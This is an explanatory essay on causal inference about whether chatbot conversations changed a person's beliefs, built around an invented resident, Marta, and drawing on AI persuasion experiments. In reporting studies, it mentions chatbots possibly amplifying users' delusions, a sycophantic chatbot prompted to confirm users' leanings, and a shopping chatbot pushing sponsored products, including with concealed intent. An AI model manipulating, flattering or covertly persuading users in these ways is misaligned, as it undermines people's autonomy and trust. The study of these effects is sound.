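# Inferring causal influence on a person's beliefs from records of AI exposure

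## What an exposure log shows, and what a causal claim adds

People discuss politics, money and health with chatbots, and the companies that run them often keep the text. An exposure log is a time-stamped record of what a person and AI systems said to each other. Researchers and litigants now want to use such records to show that a chatbot changed what someone believed or did. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) mentions seven lawsuits that two legal groups filed against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations that include delusions and suicide.

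An exposure log records what happened. A causal claim compares that with what would have happened otherwise, for example if the person had spent the same three months without the chatbot, and no record of the actual three months includes that alternative.

Marta is an invented person used here as a running example. Over three months, she discusses a housing scheme planned for her town with a general assistant, a search tool that summarizes its results, and a companion app (a chatbot that acts as a friend). She rates her support for the scheme at 35 out of 100 before the first conversation and 70 after the last. This 35-point rise is her belief shift, meaning the difference between her stated belief before and after the exposure, whatever caused it.

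### What a complete log would contain

A complete log of Marta's conversations would contain every message she sent and received, with timestamps. It would identify each system and the exact model version, since a company can replace the model without changing the product's name. It would also include the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything), any search results or files the system used, and whatever the system had stored about Marta from earlier conversations.

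Logs in practice can hold much less. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that writes common formats for monitoring software, has a draft standard for recording calls to generative models, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. It has fields for the model requested and the model that answered, a conversation identifier, the settings, and the messages and system instructions. Only the operation name and provider name are always required. The messages and system instructions are "Opt-In" and carry a warning that they may contain sensitive information, so a company could follow the standard and keep a log without any of the conversation's text.

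The role of stored memory is even harder to determine. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and what it remembers can change over time. Some answers list the sources used for personalization, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor, and shared links omit it. Temporary chats do not appear in a user's history, according to OpenAI's earlier announcement *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Suppose Marta tells the assistant in the first week that her daughter cannot find a flat. In the tenth week she asks a neutral question about the scheme and gets an answer that dwells on young families because of that earlier remark. A transcript of the tenth week would not include the remark.

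Moore and colleagues gathered 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, but caution that such logs often omit part of a user's history. Much of the remaining material is unavailable to researchers because, as *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes, the corporations that run the chatbots own a large share of it.

### What even a complete log lacks

The log records only what Marta typed, and people sometimes type things they do not believe, to test an argument or play a part in a story. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label each message in the same 19 people's logs according to whether it endorsed a delusion. When three human raters judged user messages for comparison, they agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers caution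 that their labels capture the content of a message, not the belief or conviction behind it.

Marta's two ratings give us more information than most logs contain, but a good deal is still unrecorded. She may have read only the first line of a long answer, or thought of an objection and never typed it. The log also leaves out anything she heard or read about the scheme offline, whether from her landlord, the local paper or her neighbours. This last gap matters most for a causal claim, because anything offline that changed her opinion is a rival explanation of the same 35 points.

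### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians define a causal effect with potential outcomes, an idea that *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) traces to Neyman's work on agricultural field trials in 1923 and to Rubin, who popularized it in the 1970s. Let Y be Marta's support for the scheme at the end of the three months. Y(exposed) is the support she reports after the conversations she had. Y(not exposed) is the support she would have reported on the same day without them. Then:

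causal effect on Marta = Y(exposed) − Y(not exposed)

Y(exposed) is 70, and Y(not exposed) is an unknown counterfactual. If she would have stayed at 35, the effect is 35 points, equal to her belief shift. If local news and ordinary talk would have raised her rating to 60 anyway, the effect is 10. If a scandal about the developer would have lowered it to 20, the effect is 50, larger than the shift. Her starting rating of 35 can stand in for Y(not exposed) only if nothing else would have changed her rating in those three months.

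No one can observe both outcomes on the same unit, which Holland (1986) named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. *Causal Inference* (2025) treats it as a missing-data problem in which every person's row has at least one empty cell. Closer monitoring of Marta would not fill the empty cell in her row. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* describes the limit as logical, not merely statistical.

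The problem often has a practical workaround for physical objects. In Holland's example, someone who flicks a light switch on and off feels sure of knowing both outcomes. That confidence assumes that the response to each setting stays the same over time and that the earlier trial doesn't affect the later one. Both assumptions are plausible for a lamp, but neither holds for Marta, since she cannot forget an argument on request and the scheme keeps changing while she thinks about it. One could instead look for a second person and assume that they would respond exactly as she does. Matching the two on every visible trait can make that assumption plausible but cannot prove it.

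The definition also requires choosing an alternative to compare the exposure with, a step people skip in everyday talk. Holland stresses that an effect is always relative to another cause. "Not exposed" might mean that Marta spent three months without any AI, that the same three systems gave her balanced answers, or that she read the same facts in the local paper. She could end up at a different number in each case, so "did the chatbots change her mind?" has no single answer until someone names the alternative.

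A further assumption is that one person's outcome does not depend on anyone else's exposure. This is harder to defend for beliefs, because people pass arguments on to each other. If Marta's neighbour took his arguments from the same assistant and repeated them to her, deleting her own conversations would remove only part of the assistant's influence on her.

### Confounding and randomization

Even when we can't determine the effect on one person, we may be able to estimate the average effect over a group. The average effect equals the average of Y(exposed) minus the average of Y(not exposed), and the two averages can be estimated from different people. Whether this gives a sound estimate depends on how people came to be exposed.

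Confounding occurs when something else affects both exposure and belief, creating a link between them. For example, people who hope to buy a home may ask chatbots about housing more often and also favour new building. Chatbot users would then support the scheme more than other people do, even if no chatbot had changed anyone's mind.

Holland shows how large the resulting error is in the simple case where exposure has the same effect on everyone:

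observed difference = causal effect + (average Y(not exposed) among the exposed − average Y(not exposed) among the unexposed)

Suppose conversations with chatbots add 5 points to the support of anyone who has them, and that the people who have them would have averaged 55 without them, while those who don't average 40. The users then average 60, so comparing the two groups gives a difference of 20 points, of which 15 are confounding. Nobody can see this error from the two averages, because the users' average without the conversations, 55, is never observed.

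Randomization means letting chance decide who is exposed. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of 2,000 residents to decide who discusses the scheme with a chatbot. Apart from chance differences, the two groups would have had the same average support without those discussions, and the term in brackets is zero.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), each participant completed ten decision tasks in random order. They decided some without AI, some after talking to a baseline chatbot, and some after talking to a more sycophantic chatbot, one more inclined to side with the user. The two chatbots differed only in their system prompts, and the sycophantic one was instructed to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Participants opened the conversation and could say at once which way they leaned. In an ordinary log, a user's leaning and the chatbot's agreement appear together,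 so an analyst has little basis for separating their effects. This study randomized how agreeable the chatbot was, so people with similar leanings got different replies. Although each participant experienced all three conditions, the study cannot show how the chatbot affected one person's decision on one task, because nobody made the same decision both with and without it.

Ordinary chat logs have no such random assignment. Nobody designed them to diagnose causes, as *Long-term Measurements* points out, but they have the advantage of recording how people really use the systems.

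### Three questions that people run together

Even if chatbots persuade people and Marta talked to chatbots, it doesn't follow that a message in her log persuaded her. These are three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A randomized experiment can estimate what such exposure does on average, but that average may be a poor guide to its effect on Marta. An average effect of 5 points could mean that everyone moves by 5, or that one person in ten moves by 50 and the rest do not move. Holland notes that when effects vary widely, the average "may be irrelevant" to a particular unit, however carefully researchers estimate it. A larger experiment does not solve this problem. As *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) explains, each person contributes only one of the two outcomes, so researchers never obtain a sample of the pairs.

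**Did it change this person?** *The Probability of Causation* (2017) separates inference about the effects of causes from inference about the causes of effects. Whether an aspirin would help Ann's headache is a question of the first kind, and trials on other people give fairly direct evidence about it. An example of the second is whether an aspirin she has already taken made her headache go away. Marta's case is of this second kind, as are most disputes in court. Expert testimony from epidemiology concerns groups, and its relevance to an individual case is "at best indirect". On stated assumptions, though, group evidence can put bounds on the probability of necessity, which is the probability that a person who was exposed and now holds a belief would not hold it without the exposure.

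Randomly assigning people to a chatbot does not show which message in a conversation changed their beliefs. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a researcher who randomly assigns a therapist and an internet troll to the same uncivil chatbot. The therapist steers the conversation towards civility, while the troll answers with an insult and the exchange escalates. Each person's character shapes the messages that follow, and it probably also shapes the attitudes the researcher measures afterwards. This confounds the effect of the messages even though the chatbot was assigned at random. Fresh and Shin therefore define the effect of a message with the conversation history, everything said before it, held fixed. The assistant's answer to Marta in the sixth week followed from what she had asked until then, so estimating its effect means comparing it with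 a different answer at the same point in the same conversation.

### Four histories behind one log

Any of the following could lie behind Marta's log, word for word.

- The assistant persuaded her. She came with doubts about traffic and rents, and its answers removed them.
- She was already changing her mind and went to the systems for agreement. This is a common enough way to use them: *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) names seeking affirmation of existing views as one of the two dominant uses of opinionated AI.
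- A neighbour persuaded her over several evenings. She took his points to the three systems as questions and never mentioned him.
- The assistant and the search tool each gave her reasons that would have been enough without the other. Messages of this kind are redundant: removing either one changes nothing.

The table gives each history in its pure form, with invented numbers. In every row Marta starts at 35 and ends at 70.

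| What happened | Her support without any of the three systems | Effect of all three together | Her support without the assistant only | Effect of the assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant persuaded her | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| She was already changing her mind | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| A neighbour persuaded her | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| The assistant and the search tool were each enough | 35 | 35 | 70 | 0 |

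A real case would probably mix these accounts. The log may also contain hints. For example, if Marta wrote in the first week that she had begun to like the scheme, that would favour the account in which she sought agreement. Her not mentioning the neighbour is much weaker evidence, since she had no particular reason to bring him up.

The order of events does not show which account is correct. Suppose the neighbour argues for the scheme on Monday, Marta repeats his argument to the assistant on Tuesday, and on Wednesday she writes about the scheme more favourably. The assistant's answer comes before Wednesday's message and would help an analyst predict it, even though Monday's conversation caused the change. Mehta and colleagues call temporal dependence necessary but not sufficient for causal influence. Order becomes harder to interpret over three months and three systems, because an early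 answer can shift Marta's opinion slightly and so change what she asks next. This is a form of time-varying confounding.

Mehta and colleagues faced the same choice between explanations in a much more serious case. Chatbots may have amplified the delusions of the people in their sample, or the delusions may have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbots replied. An experiment could in principle decide between the two, but it would have meant deliberately provoking long delusional episodes in people. The researchers judged that unethical and used the timing of the messages instead.

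## Persuasion experiments with chatbots and what their averages measure

Researchers can't ethically deepen someone's delusion on purpose, but they can reasonably try to move a volunteer's opinion of a tax or a planning rule by a few points. Tens of thousands of people have taken part in such experiments, which provide the clearest evidence that conversations with chatbots change beliefs. Each experiment estimates an average effect, and what that average means for a log like Marta's depends on what the control group did, when people gave their ratings and how closely the conversations resembled ordinary use.

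### The design step by step

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. All four were preregistered, meaning that the researchers filed their plans before collecting data. The first three measured political attitudes and followed these steps:

1. The participant rates a statement about British policy on three questions, each from 0 to 100. The average is the first rating.
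2. Software randomly assigns the participant to a persuader or to a control chat, in which ChatGPT-4o discusses a neutral, non-political topic.
3. The two exchange text messages for 2 to 10 turns. The median persuasive conversation took 6 turns and 14 minutes.
4. The participant answers the same three questions again.
5. Five to ten months later, the researchers invite everyone back to answer them once more.

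The difference between the two groups' average second ratings estimates the average effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also adjust for the issue and for each person's first rating, which mainly makes the estimate more precise.

Subtracting the first rating from the second without a control group can misstate a chatbot's effect. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) shows how large this error would have been in one experiment, which analysed only people who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory at 50 or more out of 100. Average belief fell by 14.6 points after a dialogue in which GPT-5.2 argued against the theory, and by 1.4 points among people who talked to the chatbot about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. People who happen to give an unusually high first rating tend to give a slightly lower second one, whatever comes in between. The debunking therefore lowered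 belief by about 13 points. The error was small because the ratings were only minutes apart, and it could be larger for Marta, whose ratings are three months apart.

Dropouts can bias even a randomized comparison. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run shortly after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. In it, 32 people dropped out of the debunking dialogue, 3 out of an unrelated chat, and none out of a group that read a list of facts. If the people the chatbot annoyed most were the ones who left, the results from those who stayed would make it look more persuasive than it was. The researchers therefore counted everyone who left as having not changed their beliefs. They also calculated a worst case by removing the most extreme ratings from the groups with fewer dropouts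 (a method called Lee bounds). The effect on participants' own theories, measured against the unrelated chat, remained, but the advantage over the list of facts became too uncertain to rule out zero.

### Chatbots against skilled human persuaders

In the first three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI models to persuade by supplying information, the approach that had worked best in earlier research. They compared the models with five groups of people, and the best performers in every group except the random laypeople could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They also chose the ten policy statements by vote, picking those they expected to argue most persuasively.

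| Human persuaders | Their effect against the control chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's own effect was about 13 or 14 points, depending on which experiments one pools. The lead in the last row comes from the coaching experiment alone. Coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions in which debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards the debaters used more facts, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance.

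Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and reply length made a much larger difference. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. With these limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The experiment randomly assigned people to the slowed-down or the unrestricted AI, so we can conclude that the restriction made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive. It is less certain which part of the restriction mattered, because replies became shorter and slower and also contained fewer checkable factual claims, down from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the number of claims as the explanation, because it accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 human and AI conditions. But they did not randomize the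 number of claims separately from length and speed. They also say they cannot tell from their data why more claims persuade. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a given person finds convincing.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children, or to a control chatbot, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This shows that chatbots can change what people do as well as their answers on a scale, though the sum was small and the researchers had just given participants the money.

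### Facts, instructions and model versions

An earlier set of experiments used the same basic design on beliefs that many psychologists had thought evidence could hardly change. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory and asked them to describe it and give their reasons. In the treatment group, GPT-4 Turbo argued against those reasons for three rounds, or about eight minutes. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, this lowered belief by 16.8 points in the first study and 12.3 in the second, roughly 20% of the original belief. In the first study, 27.4% of the treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

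In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of this conversation at a time. The standard version reduced belief by 10.9 points. The reduction was 9.1 points when they told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, 11.6 when they instructed the model to inform people instead of persuading them, 11.9 when they presented the exchange as a debate, and 13.8 when they roughly halved the length of the replies. The effect was clearly weaker only when the model had to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, which reduced belief by 3.8 points. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so telling people about the AI's aim could have weakened the effect by several points without the experiment detecting it.

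In the same experiments, participants rated a summary of their theory written by a language model, and the summary often included the evidence they had given. They might therefore have lowered their second rating because they rejected a piece of that evidence, while believing the theory as much as before. But when Costello and colleagues kept the evidence out of the summary, ratings still fell by 13.3 points, so this explanation is unlikely.

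Political opinions show a similar pattern. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, assigned 76,977 people in Britain to conversations with 19 models on 707 issues. The persuasive conditions moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. Models told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point on average, which gives little support to the fear that chatbots persuade mainly by exploiting personal data. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

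The version of a model mattered more than its size. The researchers estimate that ten times more computing power in training would add 1.6 points. Two releases of GPT-4o, which they treat as equal in scale, differed by about twice that. The August 2024 release moved opinion by 8.6 points and the March 2025 release by 11.8. If Marta's log listed the model only as "GPT-4o", an analyst would not know which average applied, even if everything else about the experiment matched her case.

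### What the control condition leaves in the estimate

Researchers have used quite different control conditions to represent "not exposed". In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, a 2026 comparison of chatbots, the control participants watched a non-political video or looked at a blank page. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the experiment with the more and less agreeable chatbots, the control group went straight to the final decision, while the other participants first spent two and a half to four minutes discussing their decision task with a chatbot. The difference between those groups therefore includes any effect that a few extra minutes of thinking would have had without a chatbot.

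When the control group has an unrelated chat, both groups type to an AI, wait for its replies and answer the same questions twice, so the estimate excludes the effects of doing those things. It still includes the effects of spending time on the topic and learning any facts about it. Testing whether the conversation did more than the facts alone requires a control group that gets the facts.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues included both kinds of control. Their second experiment, about a week after the assassination of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, included 1,042 people with conspiratorial views about the killing. One group debated with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tried to talk them out of those views. A second group argued with the same model about whether cats or dogs make better companions, and a third read 15 fact-checked points about the killing. The table shows the estimated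 effect of the debunking dialogue on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Against the unrelated chat | Against the list of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the participant's own theory | −7.5 | −6.5 |
| Belief in a cover-up or conspiracy | −7.5 | −5.9 |
| Belief in hidden or undisclosed factors | −7.6 | −6.2 |
| Trust in the official explanation | +5.1 | +2.2 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Both columns use the same conversations from the debunking group. Whether the dialogue increased trust in the official explanation depends on whether it is compared with a chat about pets or with reading a list of the facts. In the earlier Trump experiment, the effect on belief in a cover-up was 7.0 points compared with the unrelated chat and 3.2 points compared with the list. Even the comparison with the list does not isolate the effect of conversation, because the chatbot could also choose facts that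 answered each person's own reasons.

A single written message is a closer comparison. In the 2025 study of political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive than one by GPT-4.5, so the message had about 71% or 66% of the effect of a conversation. In the conspiracy study, *Just the Facts*, a tailored message kept an estimated 79% of the effect, with a wide margin of error. These results are close, although Costello and colleagues conclude from theirs that dialogue is unnecessary for a large effect.

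*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that 61.2% of participants in a shopping experiment chose a sponsored product when a chatbot actively promoted it. That was 38.8 points more than with a search page that only placed sponsored products, and 34.4 points more than with a chatbot that only placed them. A lawyer asking what the chatbot did would want the 38.8-point difference, while a designer deciding whether to remove the sales talk would want the 34.4-point difference.

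For Marta, an unrelated chat corresponds to three months in which she gave the housing scheme no extra thought, and a list of facts corresponds to reading the council's leaflet.

### How long the effects last

Studies differ widely on how long the effects last. In the 2024 conspiracy study, Costello and colleagues found no significant change in belief between the end of the conversation and follow-ups ten days and two months later. In the 2025 political study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports a faster decline. A five-minute chat made Democrats 9.75 points warmer towards Republicans than a chat about cats and dogs did, but most of that difference had disappeared a week later. A much smaller experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*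 (2026), still found a shift in moral judgements after two weeks.

In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reached 2,782 of the 4,055 people from their three attitude experiments. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

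Part of the disagreement may come from the topics studied. Someone who gives up a belief about the moon landing may hear nothing more about it for two months, whereas people hear arguments about immigration or tax every day from all sides. None of these experiments tested this explanation by following both kinds of belief over the same period.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues also tested whether debunking one conspiracy theory makes people less receptive to the next. Two months after the first Trump experiment, people from the debunking group were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the debunking had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later church shooting. It lowered belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points, but this effect shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant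 once the researchers adjusted for who had returned to the survey. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right.

Because persuasion can decay, the date of a logged conversation affects how much of its influence could remain. If persuasion about Marta's scheme fades as it did for the British policy issues, a conversation in the first week would contribute much less to her final rating than the same conversation on the last day. If it lasts as it did for conspiracy theories, the date might hardly matter.

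People who use chatbots every day may get new arguments before the old ones fade, but there is little evidence on this. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults each talk to one model about one topic (climate change, health misinformation or math anxiety) once a week for four weeks. Participants' conviction in their initial views stayed largely stable. The study randomly assigned each person to one of four models but had no group without AI, so it cannot show how the conversations affected conviction compared with having none. Without them, conviction might have dropped or risen. Participants also estimated how much the conversations had changed their opinion, which is different from measuring the change.

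*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a longer randomized trial, in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers varied the subject of the conversations and whether people typed or spoke. Four weeks of assigned conversations shifted people's preferences about whom to talk to. Repeated use can therefore change some preferences, but this result doesn't show that it changes opinions on issues such as housing. Many participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments returned for several sessions, but within an experiment each session was about a different issue. The researchers leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

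### From a paid session to an ordinary log

Most logged conversations differ greatly from these sessions. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) classified what users wrote in 4.30 million publicly released conversations and found political content in 3.9% of them. People mostly asked for information, a draft or help with a document, and few of the political exchanges contained an explicit opinion. The users are not a random sample, since they had agreed to release their chats, tried models on a comparison site or shared a link. Still, Marta is probably more likely to ask an assistant to summarize the planning notice than to debate it for 14 minutes.

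One reason to expect a smaller effect per conversation in ordinary use is that the researchers paid people to discuss an assigned topic. Both Hackenburg papers question whether many people would sustain such conversations outside a survey. The choice of issues also pushes the estimate up. In the 2026 experiments, debaters picked the statements they thought they could argue best, and the first experiment of the 2025 study used issues with moderate initial support to leave room for opinions to change.

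The timing of the second rating has the same effect. Participants give it within minutes of the conversation, and the fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 shows how much of the change can disappear afterwards. Some of the immediate change may also have come from a wish to please the researchers. Costello, Rabb and colleagues cite earlier work which found that this is not a meaningful problem in anonymous online experiments, and Hackenburg and colleagues argue that it could hardly explain effects that last for months. This second argument gives more support to the 1.9 points that lasted than to the 11 that did not.

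The evidence is mixed on whether instructing a model to persuade also inflates the results. The model that Costello and colleagues told only to inform people reduced conspiracy beliefs as much as the one they told to persuade. An ordinary assistant that answers a question with relevant facts may therefore change beliefs without anyone intending it. But the model told only to inform still gave counterarguments to a specific belief, while an assistant in ordinary use often has no such target and may even support whatever the user already thinks. Suppose it moves half its users 5 points towards a housing scheme and the other half 5 points away. The average effect on support is zero, although every user has changed. Persuasion experiments avoid this cancellation because the researchers fix the direction in advance.

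Other differences suggest that experiments underestimate the influence of ordinary use. A log can contain dozens of conversations, while most experiments measure the effect of one. Regular users presumably trust their assistant more than the average participant does. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments on conspiracy beliefs with 2,594 people and found that the effect was about 2 points larger for each step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI. Even people with low trust moved by more than 10 points.

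People may also be less guarded in ordinary use than in experiments. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a similar effect from a general warning before the chat. In the shopping experiment, a "Sponsored" label and a briefing lowered the share of sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5%. A volunteer who has just rated a policy and then meets a chatbot arguing for it can guess that it is trying to persuade them. Marta has no such cue when she asks for a summary of a planning notice. However, hidden persuasion isn't necessarily stronger. When the researchers instructed the shopping chatbot to conceal its intent, the share fell to 40.7%.

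For several differences, even the direction of the effect is unknown. People who choose to discuss a subject with a chatbot may be unusually open to persuasion or unusually settled in their views. A decision with real consequences, such as a vote or a house purchase, might make people more careful or more eager for advice. Outside events are another source of confounding in a log, and they can change how people talk to chatbots. Zu found that after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Trump, American users' political messages became more opinionated, more emotional and more extreme, while comparable conversations in other countries did not.

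Hackenburg and colleagues also note that researchers don't yet know how often conversations with AI displace other persuasion. A control chat about a neutral topic matches only the cases where they don't.

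## From an average effect to one person's belief

Suppose an experiment closely matched Marta's situation, with residents of similar towns, the same three AI systems, three months of ordinary use, and a control group that didn't use them. It would give a sound estimate of the average effect on people like her. To say anything about Marta herself, we would still have to infer from that average the probability that she would not support the housing scheme today if she had never talked to the systems.

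### Asking beforehand and asking afterwards

*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the problem with a lawsuit from 2014. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them type 2 diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes (general causation) and that it had caused the diabetes in two women chosen as test cases (specific causation). The court found that they had not established general causation for doses of 10 to 40 mg, though it could be considered for 80 mg, and that they could not establish specific causation in the test cases. Pfizer won.

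Before taking Lipitor, a woman can ask about the effects of causes. Once she has taken it and developed diabetes, she can ask whether the drug caused it, which is a question about the causes of effects, like Ann's about the aspirin she had already taken. Dawid and Musio point out that both events are then known and only the relationship between them is uncertain.

Marta's case is of this second kind, and the probability of necessity quantifies the uncertainty. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) defines it for causes and outcomes that are either present or absent, so we count a rating above 50 as support. Marta then went from not supporting the scheme (35) to supporting it (70). We can read her probability of necessity as the share of exposed supporters, matching her in everything we know about her, who would not support the scheme without the exposure.

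### Why the answer is a range

Let p1 be the share of exposed people who support the scheme and p0 the share of unexposed people who do. Exposure could persuade a person, push them away, or make no difference to someone who would support the scheme anyway or oppose it anyway. A randomized experiment estimates only two sums of these groups:

p1 = persuaded + would support it anyway

p0 = pushed away + would support it anyway

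Suppose p1 is 0.40 and p0 is 0.30. The table shows two very different populations of 100 people that would both produce this result.

| | Nobody pushed away | As many pushed away as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded | 10 | 40 |
| Would support it anyway | 30 | 0 |
| Pushed away | 0 | 30 |
| Would oppose it anyway | 60 | 30 |
| Supporters if everyone is exposed | 40 | 40 |
| Supporters if nobody is exposed | 30 | 30 |
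| Probability of necessity | 10/40 = 0.25 | 40/40 = 1 |

The probability of necessity for an exposed supporter therefore lies somewhere between 0.25 and 1. The general formula is:

max(0, (p1 − p0)/p1) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)

The lower bound holds because exposure raises the share of supporters by p1 − p0, so it must have persuaded at least that share of people. The upper bound holds because everyone it persuaded would otherwise have been a non-supporter, and without exposure the share of non-supporters is 1 − p0. Tian and Pearl show that these bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further data or assumptions. Even an experiment with a million people would leave the range just as wide, because the range doesn't come from sampling error.

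A stronger effect raises the lower bound. If p1 is 0.60 and p0 is 0.25, the probability is at least 0.35/0.60, or 0.58, and could be as high as 1. The upper bound falls below 1 only when p1 and p0 add up to more than 1. If a popular scheme has 80% support among exposed people and 60% among unexposed people, the probability is between 0.25 and 0.50. The upper bound is 0.50 because, of the 80 supporters in every 100 exposed people, at most 40 would have opposed the scheme without exposure.

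Some persuasion experiments give a much higher lower bound. In the first of the 2024 conspiracy studies by Costello and colleagues, 27.4% of treated participants ended below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The formula therefore gives a probability of at least 0.91 that a treated participant who ended below the midpoint would not have done so without the dialogue. The bound is high because few people in the control group gave up their theory in the few minutes the study lasted. Over three months of local news, many residents might come to support a housing scheme on their own, which would make p0 larger and the lower bound smaller.

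To apply these numbers to Marta, the analyst must also assume that she resembles the participants in every known relevant respect, and that her decision to use chatbots reveals nothing more about what she would believe without them. *The Probability of Causation* calls such assumptions "highly restrictive" and warns that they will often be inappropriate.

### Can an argument push people away?

If exposure pushes nobody away from the belief, the share of people it persuades is exactly p1 − p0, and the probability of necessity equals its lower bound, which is 0.25 in the example. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, call it "no backlash" and divide the population into people who are already persuaded, never persuadable, or persuadable by the message.

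The persuasion rate is easy to confuse with the probability of necessity. The persuasion rate is the share of people won over among those who would otherwise not support the scheme, here 10 out of 70, or 14%. The probability of necessity is the share of exposed supporters who were won over, here the same 10 people out of 40, or 25%. A chatbot that persuades 14% of non-supporters may therefore account for 25% of the supporters among its users.

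When p1 and p0 stay the same, backlash raises the probability that the chatbots changed Marta's mind. If the chatbots pushed away 5 people in 100, they must have persuaded 15 to produce the same totals, and the probability rises to 15/40, or 0.375. Assuming no backlash therefore favours anyone arguing that the chatbots were not responsible.

The assumption may not hold for persuasion. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) lists distrust, annoyance and perceived coercion as reasons a message might move someone the wrong way. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that conversations with less persuasive models often reinforced participants' original stance. Reinforcement alone does not violate the yes-or-no version of the assumption, though, because someone who moves from 35 to 20 opposed the scheme before and still opposes it. That version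 fails only if someone who would have supported the scheme without the chatbot now does not.

An experiment can refute monotonicity by finding that exposure lowers support overall, but a rise in support doesn't confirm it. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) discusses a government's attempt to change students' views through a school curriculum. The estimates showed no significant reversals, but some students may still have reacted against the curriculum because they found it coercive.

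How plausible the assumption is for Marta depends on what the systems were doing. A chatbot that argues for the scheme with relevant facts probably turns few supporters into opponents. But an ordinary assistant that tends to agree with its users might strengthen the doubts of someone who was close to supporting the scheme, in which case the assumption fails.

### Doubled risk and beliefs that were coming anyway

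Epidemiologists call p1/p0 the relative risk. The lower bound equals 1 − 1/(relative risk), so a relative risk above 2 puts the probability of necessity above 0.5. This is the basis for the rule that a doubled risk makes causation "more likely than not", the usual standard of proof in civil cases. In the examples above, 0.60 against 0.25 gives a relative risk of 2.4, which is above the threshold, while 0.40 against 0.30 gives 1.33, which is below it.

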